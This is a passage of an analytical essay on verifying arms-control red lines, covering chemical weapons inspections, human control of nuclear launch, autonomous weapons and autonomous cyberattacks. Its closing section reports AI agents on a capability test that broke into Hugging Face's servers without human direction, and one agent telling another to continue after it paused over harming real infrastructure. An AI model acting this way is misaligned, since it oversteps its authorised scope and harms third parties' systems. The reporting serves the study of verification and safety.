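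The Germans wrongly believed that the Allies also had nerve agents, reportedly in part because American journals had stopped publishing research on related chemicals. The usual explanation is that wartime censors were protecting work on insecticides. The gap was a real sign of secret research, but the Germans were wrong about what was being researched.

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of poison gas, so producing tabun did not violate it. The Treaty of Versailles had separately forbidden Germany to manufacture poison gas, but Allied inspectors left in 1927 and Hitler repudiated the treaty's military clauses in 1935, so no one could inspect Dyhernfurth when it opened.

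Libya's plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, was much easier to spot. Libya began building it in the mid-1980s and called it a pharmaceutical factory. By the end of 1987 American officials were telling reporters that Libya seemed to be preparing to make chemical weapons there. Satellites had photographed the construction, and a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had supplied plans and equipment. Intelligence agencies also reportedly intercepted calls in which Libyans asked the company for help with a leak. Most of these clues came from building and supplying the plant, so they were available before it had made much gas.

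The United States still couldn't accuse Libya of breaking a treaty, because making mustard gas was legal. It pressured West Germany instead, and in 1990 a German court sent Imhausen's director to prison over the exports. That March, smoke rose over Rabta and early American reports described serious fire damage. Later satellite pictures showed the plant standing, and analysts suspected that Libya had staged the fire, as a government can do when it knows satellites are overhead.

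Iraq also used a civilian cover, running its main programme under the name of a pesticide enterprise. It made its first mustard gas in 1981 and revealed the programme by using gas on Iranian troops from 1983. But outsiders learned the programme's size only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and surrender its chemical weapons.

The inspectors, from a body called UNSCOM, had powers that few sovereign states would accept. They could enter any site without notice, take samples and fly surveillance aircraft. They supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 filled and empty munitions. Even so, Iraq hid the scale of its work on VX, a more persistent nerve agent than sarin. Import records made the inspectors suspicious, and Iraq began to make partial admissions. Then, in August 1995, Saddam Hussein's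 son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal, so it led inspectors to a chicken farm holding more than half a million pages of documents. It later admitted making 3.9 tonnes of VX.

Without UNSCOM's persistence, Iraq would have had little reason to make even partial admissions. But although UNSCOM had four years, a defeated opponent and nearly unlimited access, it still benefited greatly from a defector.

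### What the Chemical Weapons Convention added

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a weapon, including chemicals not on the treaty's lists, so a state can't escape it by inventing a new poison. But inspectors can't always recognise a breach from the chemical alone, because a chemical such as chlorine is legal for treating water and banned only as a weapon.

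Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The OPCW's inspectors then visit declared sites. They carried out over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, and reached over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These routine inspections are cooperative and verify declarations, so a factory that a government leaves off its declaration will not receive one.

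The treaty's drafters knew this and added the challenge inspection, which lets any member ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Otherwise inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the host must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets.

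The host could thus have five days between notice and entry. That is enough time to drive away a few dozen bombs, although inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site while they wait to enter. Removing every trace of nerve agent production from pipes, walls and soil would be much harder.

The host has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no government has ever requested one. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without using the procedure. A request has disadvantages for the government that makes it. Naming a site reveals some of what its intelligence agencies know, and an inspection that finds nothing helps the suspect. The accused state may demand an inspection in return, and if the Council judges the request an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay.

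Fear of a challenge inspection may still have kept some governments from cheating, though nobody would know if it had. But no one has carried out such an inspection in almost 30 years, so the threat probably deters less than it did at first.

The destruction of declared stocks has been a much clearer success. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, bringing the total verified since 1997 to 72,304.34 tonnes. The OPCW (2023) described this as every stockpile that its members had declared. The weapons came from eight states and were mostly left over from the Cold War, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Milestone along the way to disarmament*. This record shows that inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the weapons it declares.

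The total cannot show whether any country declared everything it had. Syria's declared chemicals made up about 1.8 percent of it. If Syria had declared nothing, the OPCW could still have announced that all declared stocks were gone. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) reported that four members, Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria, were suspected of keeping undeclared stocks. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the treaty, so they did not have to declare anything.

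Tonnage is also a poor measure of danger. It made sense when the worry was armies shelling each other for months, but an assassin needs only a tiny amount of a chemical agent.

### What members left off their declarations

Libya renounced chemical weapons in December 2003, joined the Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas. The OPCW had been overseeing Libya's disarmament for seven years when rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. The new authorities then declared more mustard gas and several hundred artillery shells. Few people had publicly doubted Gaddafi's declaration, and the shells might still be in storage if the revolution hadn't happened.

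Russia's omission was more serious. In the early 1970s Soviet chemists secretly began developing a family of nerve agents later known as Novichok. Some could be made as two less toxic ingredients and mixed shortly before use, which made production easier to hide in ordinary chemical plants. In October 1987 the Soviet Union invited foreign diplomats to its Shikhany test site and displayed its chemical munitions, but did not mention the new agents.

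Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov revealed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, after it had been secret for about two decades. Mirzayanov had been responsible for protecting the institute behind the work from foreign spies. The Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets, which made his story more credible, and dropped the case in 1994. Russia later joined the Convention and declared about 40,000 tonnes of other agents, which it finished destroying in 2017, but it has never declared a Novichok programme.

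In March 2018 someone put a Novichok agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. Britain blames Russian operatives and also holds Russia responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020, a position it repeated in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies both accusations.

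The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury chemical and noted its high purity. But these findings could not establish where the makers had produced it, or whether they had produced it recently or kept it since before the ban. A poisoning proves that someone has the agent, but it does not give an outsider enough information to find the factory.

Some governments had known more than they admitted. German news organisations reported in 2018 that a Russian scientist had given Germany's foreign intelligence service a sample of a Novichok agent in the 1990s, and that several allies had learned its composition. Yet the Convention's lists did not include Novichok agents until 2020. Publicly identifying a hidden programme has drawbacks, and in this case it also risked spreading the recipe.

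Syria provides the best evidence of what inspectors can miss, because a new government has let them look. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 after the sarin attack on Ghouta. The OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria surrendered and all 27 production facilities it declared, but inspectors soon found inconsistencies. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues reported since 2014, of which only seven had been resolved by 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

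For a decade, outsiders had good reason to think Syria's declaration was false but didn't know where the missing weapons were. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead. One target, the Barzah research centre, was a questionable choice, since OPCW inspectors had visited it the previous year and reported no prohibited activity.

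An inspection would have been less dangerous than missiles, and it might have produced evidence that Syria's allies found harder to dismiss. But it would probably not have found the hidden arsenal. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 locations, besides the 26 Syria declared, may have been involved in chemical weapons work. A challenge inspection covers one named site, and picking the wrong one would have let Assad claim he had been vindicated.

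Assad fell in December 2024, and the OPCW began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. By January 2026 the evidence was still modest. A senior disarmament official told the Security Council that at least two places might need to be declared, and that the work ahead would probably be more complex than eleven years earlier (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained one chemical warfare agent, and further samples contained another.

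In May 2026, a team searching undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria found dozens of chemical munitions. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) adds that the same type of bomb was used on Khan Shaykhun. Syria had hidden the munitions from inspectors for more than twelve and a half years after the Convention took effect there.

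Syria has since declared another production facility, two storage sites and a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents, as Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* reported in September. The OPCW had correctly verified that all 27 previously declared production facilities were gone, but Syria had at least one more. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, which were unfilled. It was the first verified destruction of chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Inspectors identified more suspected production or weapons equipment in early November, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

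Finding the munitions took exceptional help from Syria's new government. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that by June the government had arranged 32 inspection visits and provided over 60,000 pages of documents. By October it had submitted more than 100,000 documents, and 18 suspects, including senior officers, were in custody, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors also interviewed former weapons scientists, but they still needed about 17 months after Assad's fall to find the munitions. By January 2026 some evidence had gone missing, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo, whose disappearance Syria's army was investigating.

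Mines, damaged buildings and missing records have slowed the search, and inspectors left the country for part of the spring because of security threats. In March the OPCW (2026) said it had begun a full reassessment of the programme, including an inventory of every related site. France told the Security Council in June that the finds were only starting to reveal how much Assad had hidden. Russia accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly, and the documents did come from Assad's enemies. But the central finding does not depend on the new government's claims, because the inspectors saw the munitions themselves and laboratories analysed the barrels.

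If a search takes this long with the host's full cooperation, a search that a government is determined to obstruct is unlikely to succeed. Attribution is simple, though, because a weapons factory or store on territory that a government controls is hard to blame on anyone else.

### The al-Shifa factory and Iraq in 2003

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa two weeks earlier, and the Clinton administration claimed that the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. Its main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the plant. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

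The case weakened quickly. The sample came from outside the factory, and the administration never released the full laboratory results or allowed an independent team to repeat the test. Journalists and foreign engineers who knew the plant described it as an ordinary medicine factory. A chemist working for the owner's lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins, although he was not neutral and the chemical might have broken down. Sudan lost one of its main sources of medicine when the factory was destroyed, and in 1999 the United States unfroze the owner's assets without admitting a mistake.

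Sudan had not yet joined the Convention, so no challenge inspection was possible. Sudan requested a UN investigation after the attack, but the United States opposed one.

The error about Iraq was far larger. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it made in the previous year. UN inspectors returned that November after a four-year absence. By the time they left in March 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They had found a handful of old, empty chemical warheads but no active programme, and the United States and its allies invaded despite this.

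Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that could search the country freely, concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible sign that production had resumed. American troops found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, some of which injured the soldiers who handled them. These munitions dated from before 1991 and were not the new arsenal that the 2002 estimate described.

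Part of the problem was that Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs in the war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped about 13,000. The remaining 6,500, enough to hold about 1,000 tonnes of agent, were unaccounted for. Kamel had told UN inspectors in 1995 that he had ordered the weapons destroyed, but governments gave this much less weight than his statements about Iraq's past production, which they believed.

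The inspectors' evidence in Syria looked very similar, with an inconsistent declaration, missing munitions and an evasive dictatorship. There, the gaps did conceal real weapons. Inconsistencies can show that a declaration is wrong, but inspectors can't tell from them whether weapons are hidden or records are lost.

Satellites photographed suspected Iraqi sites more often in 2002, and some American analysts took the extra truck movements in the pictures as a sign of increased activity there. A presidential commission later found that the apparent increase may simply have come from taking more pictures.

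How much an unsuccessful search should lower confidence that a programme exists depends on how often such searches find real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 80 percent sure a programme exists. If inspectors would find a real programme half the time, their finding nothing should lower its confidence to 67 percent, since 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67. If they would find it nine times out of ten, its confidence should fall to 29 percent. Nobody knew the detection rate for the inspections in Iraq, so it was unclear whether they offered weak reassurance or a strong reason to wait.

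### Programmes nobody has found

The known cases can't provide that rate. They do show how long some governments kept their secrets.

| Hidden programme or stock | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| German tabun production | 1942–1945 (about 3) | Defeat |
| Iraq's first mustard gas production | 1981–1983 (about 2) | Use |
| Full extent of Iraq's VX work | 1991–1995 (about 4, under inspection) | Inspection and a defector |
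| Libya's Rabta plant | Mid-1980s–1987 (about 2 or 3) | Intelligence |
| Libya's undeclared mustard gas | 2004–2011 (about 7) | Fall of the government |
| Soviet Novichok work | Early 1970s–1992 (about 20) | An insider |
| Syria's undeclared munitions | 2013–2026 (over 12) | Fall of the government, then inspection |

A detection rate cannot be calculated from the table, because it lists the seven programmes that were found and the total number that existed is unknown. Outsiders eventually found all the programmes if no others existed, half if seven more remain secret, and one in five if 28 do. The historical record would look the same in all three cases.

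The durations are misleading too, because they include only programmes that became known. A programme hidden since 1975 would be missing from the list, even if it were the longest, and this makes the durations look too short. Historians may also never hear of plans that were stopped early, because a government that abandons a plan after a supplier refuses an order seldom publicises the fact. Leaving these out makes the durations look too long, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

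When a government falls, its successors can open its archives, which allows a rough check on what it hid. Outsiders gained such access in Iraq in 2003, Libya in 2011 and Syria after 2024. They found undeclared weapons that the old governments of Libya and Syria had deliberately kept, but no hidden arsenal in Iraq. Earlier suspicion was a poor guide, since it was right about Syria, wrong about Iraq and largely absent for Libya. But three governments are too few for a reliable estimate, and all three had made chemical weapons before, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary member of the Convention cheats.

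## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The red line against letting AI decide on a nuclear launch restricts a use of AI, as the 1925 ban restricted a use of gas, but a breach could be harder to see than a hidden weapons factory. Every hidden chemical programme in the record included factories, drums or bombs that somebody could eventually find. A state that let AI decide on a launch might not need to build anything, because it would already have the missiles, radars and command posts. It could break the rule by updating its software or changing the instructions its officers follow.

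### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, but the paragraph containing it is about AI. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the two countries' first such statement. China's official summary made the same point, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

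A year later, most of the world's governments backed a broader text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

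The resolution is not binding. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that none of the nuclear weapons states voted for it.

Britain and France thus opposed a resolution that cites their own long-standing policy. Both promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made nearly the same promise for the United States. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants AI to launch missiles. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a statement that governments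 relying on these weapons are rarely willing to endorse.

The United States has also become more hostile to international texts on AI. In 2025 it voted against a general resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime".

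In February 2026, 85 states attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed its declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, while the United States and China did not, according to Asia Financial. The declaration's 20 non-binding principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to accept limits that their adversaries avoid.

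The newest understanding is also the vaguest. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

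VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke more generally of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A nuclear launch is surely a major military action, but Bessent's account leaves open what else counts as one.

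### From warning to launch

The American launch procedure is the best known. It begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which track the missile later in its flight. Software already sorts much of this data, and AI could help it distinguish a missile from a fire, a space launch or sunlight on clouds.

Officers then have a few minutes to assess whether the warning is real. AI could combine the sensor data with intelligence reports and estimate the probability of an attack. The most famous case of a human overruling a machine happened at this step on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He was right, and the satellites had apparently registered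 reflected sunlight as missile engines.

If the officers believe the warning, they bring the president into a conference with senior commanders, who explain the prepared response options. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less, so the president might have ten minutes or less to choose. AI could draft the options, rank them and predict how the enemy would react.

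To order a nuclear launch, the president proves his identity with a code from a card. The military then sends a short encrypted message to the launch crews, who compare it with codes they keep in a safe and turn their keys. AI could issue the order instead of the president, or carry it out instead of the crews.

The promises cover different parts of this sequence. Read literally, they would treat some possible uses of AI as follows:

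| What the AI system does | US–China statement (2024) | British and French policy | Bessent's account (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a possible missile for officers to check | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decides alone that an attack is real, after which a leader orders the response | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Recommends a response, which a leader approves without question | Unclear | Unclear | Probably allowed |
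| Orders a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The 2024 statement would let a leader keep full control of the launch order while relying on a machine to determine whether an attack is under way. It leaves out a serious danger, since a president with full control can still start a nuclear war by mistake in response to a false warning. Klare writes that many experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" the systems that inform a launch decision.

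Bessent's wording is also weaker because it describes AI making the decision with a human "involved", and a human who presses a button when told to would count as involved.

### Why outsiders could not tell

Participants in the London workshop raised the problem of rubber-stamping for military AI in general, and it applies fully to a nuclear launch. Human control depends on whether the leader would have refused a bad recommendation, and nobody can learn that by watching the leader accept a recommendation.

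Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's recommendations. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders in wartime could come to rely on these recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans. He said China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries. Resolution 80/23 raises a similar concern about shorter response times.

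A government could test its own officers by feeding them wrong recommendations during exercises and counting how many they reject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful officer catches 60 percent of these errors and a deferential one catches 5 percent. Five errors would then usually be enough to tell them apart, because the careful officer would miss all five about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01) and the deferential officer about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

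A rival government can't run this test. It would have to attend the other side's most secret exercises, trust that the planted errors were as convincing as real ones, and assume that officers would behave in a war as they do in front of foreign inspectors.

Satellites would detect a launch within minutes and the attacker's identity would probably be clear, but nothing about a missile in flight shows whether a person or a program chose to fire it. Outsiders would need to discover in advance that a state had delegated the decision to AI, since finding out after a launch would hardly matter. But a state could keep such an arrangement for decades without ever launching anything.

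### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they ordered a response, so it built a partly automated system called Perimeter to make sure that it would still retaliate. Western writers later nicknamed the system the Dead Hand.

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems. In his account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground tremors, and check whether it could still communicate with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority to fire would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving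 missiles.

The Soviet military tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service in 1985. The Western public learned of it only in October 1993, when Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it in the *New York Times*. American sensors could track the test flights of Soviet rockets, but a rocket carrying a radio transmitter looks much like one carrying a warhead. As late as 2009, when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, who had directed the CIA from 1993 to 1995, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets had been more sensible than that.

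David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but rejected it and kept the officers in the bunker. Other accounts describe a system that could fire with no human decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Outsiders have known about it for more than thirty years and still can't check whether anyone in the bunker has a real choice.

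Perimeter is an imperfect precedent. It did not use modern AI. It also broke no agreement, so the Soviet Union had less reason to hide it than a state that had promised to keep humans in control would have. Yarynich thought it made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who were sure they could retaliate later would feel less pressure to act on an unconfirmed warning.

The Soviet Union's secrecy is surprising, because an automatic threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Other governments learned of the system from an insider, as they did with Novichok. They can't count on a state to announce that it has automated part of its launch procedure, even when an announcement would serve its interests.

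### Drones that may choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, raise the same difficulty far more often. A drone's remote pilot may make all of these decisions, but the same aircraft can sometimes operate autonomously, depending on its software and settings. Public information does not always show how much a human took part in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

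One of the first public disputes of this kind concerned Libya. In 2021 a panel of UN experts reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, the year before, and that its operators could program it to attack without a data link. The panel had not established that any drone chose its own victim, though some newspapers announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that a human operator had to approve each strike.

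Investigators can gather more evidence about drones than about nuclear launch systems. Armies use drones every day, and the wrecks sometimes contain readable memory chips. A drone that follows a moving vehicle while jamming blocks its radio link is probably steering itself, though a pilot may have chosen the vehicle before losing contact. Repeated use gives outsiders many chances to catch a breach, while a nuclear power could delegate launch authority to AI without giving outsiders any chance to detect it.

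Governments have not agreed on a rule for autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its parties gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished, legally binding instrument by the end of 2026.

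About 100 countries backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). In a General Assembly committee a month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered the two-year mandate for further talks a significant achievement because it leaves a binding treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, which seems more accurate because the states that objected build many of these weapons and have two more years to deploy them.

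### Why states may keep the rule anyway

The best argument for a rule on nuclear launch is that countries have their own reasons to follow it, whether or not breaches can be detected. Few leaders want to hand over the most important decision they could face, and a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation against their own country. The gain *G* from letting AI order a launch is therefore negative, so the deterrence condition *G* < *d* × *a* × *r* × *C* holds even if the chance of detection is zero. Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma may describe military AI in general, but it fits this rule badly, because most nuclear powers would want to keep humans in charge even if their rivals didn't.

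Their public positions are consistent with this. Britain, France and the United States had policies of human control before Biden and Xi met in Lima. India told a General Assembly committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI* reported. Such statements are very easy to make, so they are modest evidence.

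The argument is weakest for a government that expects a surprise attack on its leaders. The Soviet Union expected one when it built Perimeter, and a state with a small arsenal and one vulnerable capital might today. For such a government, *G* could be positive, and no threat of punishment would offset it because a breach would almost certainly go undetected.

Self-interest also does little to prevent a drift toward automated launch. Better analysis of sensor data could catch false alarms and give a leader more time to think, so governments have good reasons to use AI in warning and planning. If the system then gives sound advice in exercise after exercise, officers may stop questioning it. The state would then be close to automated launch even though nobody had chosen to delegate the decision, and its leaders might sincerely believe they were keeping their promise.

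A commitment can still help inside a government, because officials and legislators can appeal to it when they object to a new system. In June 2026 the American senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in military uses of AI, though Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them. A commitment may also reassure rivals a little, since a state has more reason to automate its launch decisions if it believes its enemy has done so.

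### What checks could add

Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear powers to publish their policies and voluntarily tell other states how they carry them out. The A Coruña declaration also encourages governments to share information on national oversight. Both make allowances for national security, which states could use to justify withholding almost any detail of nuclear command. The United States and China supported neither text.

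Published procedures would be more useful if they were specific. Hardly any evidence could contradict a promise that "humans remain in control". A government could instead declare that two officers must confirm every attack warning from the original radar data before they see an AI system's assessment. Inspectors still couldn't check this by visiting a site, as the OPCW does with declared factories, but a leaked manual or a defector could provide evidence of a breach.

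In exchanges of doctrine, officers could ask one another how they handle a machine's warning and what counts as a "major" military action. They would learn more about each other's intentions than about actual practice. Existing forums for such talks are not working well. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The United States and China could discuss a false alarm through the AI incident channel they agreed to create in September, described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

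Governments could also demonstrate physical barriers, which are easier to show than a person's judgement. For instance, they could show visitors that a launch needs keys held by two people. But visitors could not rule out a second route for the order, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, and the host could change its software after they left. The host would also worry about teaching an enemy how to disable its command system.

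Reducing the time pressure that makes automation attractive seems more promising. Since 1998, India has sponsored a General Assembly resolution that calls for de-alerting, or keeping nuclear weapons in a state where crews can't launch them immediately. If crews needed hours to fit warheads to missiles, a leader would gain little from a machine that decides in seconds.

Inspectors could check part of such an arrangement, since under the New START treaty they counted the warheads on individual American and Russian missiles. Submarines at sea would be much harder to include, and in a crisis each side might rush to rearm before the other. Still, satellites or inspectors would have some chance of noticing crews refitting warheads, but almost no chance of noticing a change in the software.

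## Autonomous cyberattacks

A cyberattack gives its victim more evidence than a change in how another state decides on a nuclear launch, which can be made entirely within that state's territory. The attack reaches the victim's own computers, which often record it. To prove a breach of a red line against autonomous cyberattacks, however, the victim would have to establish that an intrusion took place, who was behind it, and that an AI system acted without human direction. Different organisations usually hold the evidence for each.

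### Intrusion, culprit and autonomy

The victim holds most of the evidence of the intrusion itself. Its servers log connections, commands and opened files, and investigators can often reconstruct a break-in from these records. However, the logs only help if someone reads them. A company will notice the same day if an attacker wipes its computers, but it may never find out that someone quietly copied its files.

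Identifying the culprit is harder. The logs show which machine connected to the victim, but attackers usually work through rented servers or computers they have already broken into. So investigators compare the tools, servers and choice of targets with those of earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies can sometimes do much better by watching the attackers directly. Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in the group's building.

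Attackers can also plant false clues. Parts of the malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers found that the resemblance was faked, and the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack.

The logs are least useful for showing whether an attack was autonomous. Thousands of actions in a few minutes rule out a person typing, but ordinary automated programs are just as fast. The instructions given to the AI system and what it wrote while working show whether a person chose the target or approved the attack. The developer has those records if it runs the model on its own servers, but only the attacker has them if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers.

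### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack ran from Saturday 11 July to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had detected it earlier that week.

Hugging Face investigated the attack well given the evidence it had. It recorded more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack within hours, which would normally have taken days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, but it did not know which model was involved or who was running it. It wrongly suggested that the attacker had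 either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 16 July whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert about its own network led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that its agents had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that it was the attacker, and admitted this publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

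Attribution therefore took ten days from the start of the attack and depended on two companies comparing their records. That is very fast, but still far too slow to interrupt the attack. In Willison's timeline, the agents went from a first foothold to full control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

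The evidence about autonomy came almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that no human directed the agents' actions and quotes the agents' messages to each other and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. One agent noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, and another agent then told it to go ahead. Hugging Face could not have found that exchange in its own logs because it took place on OpenAI's network.

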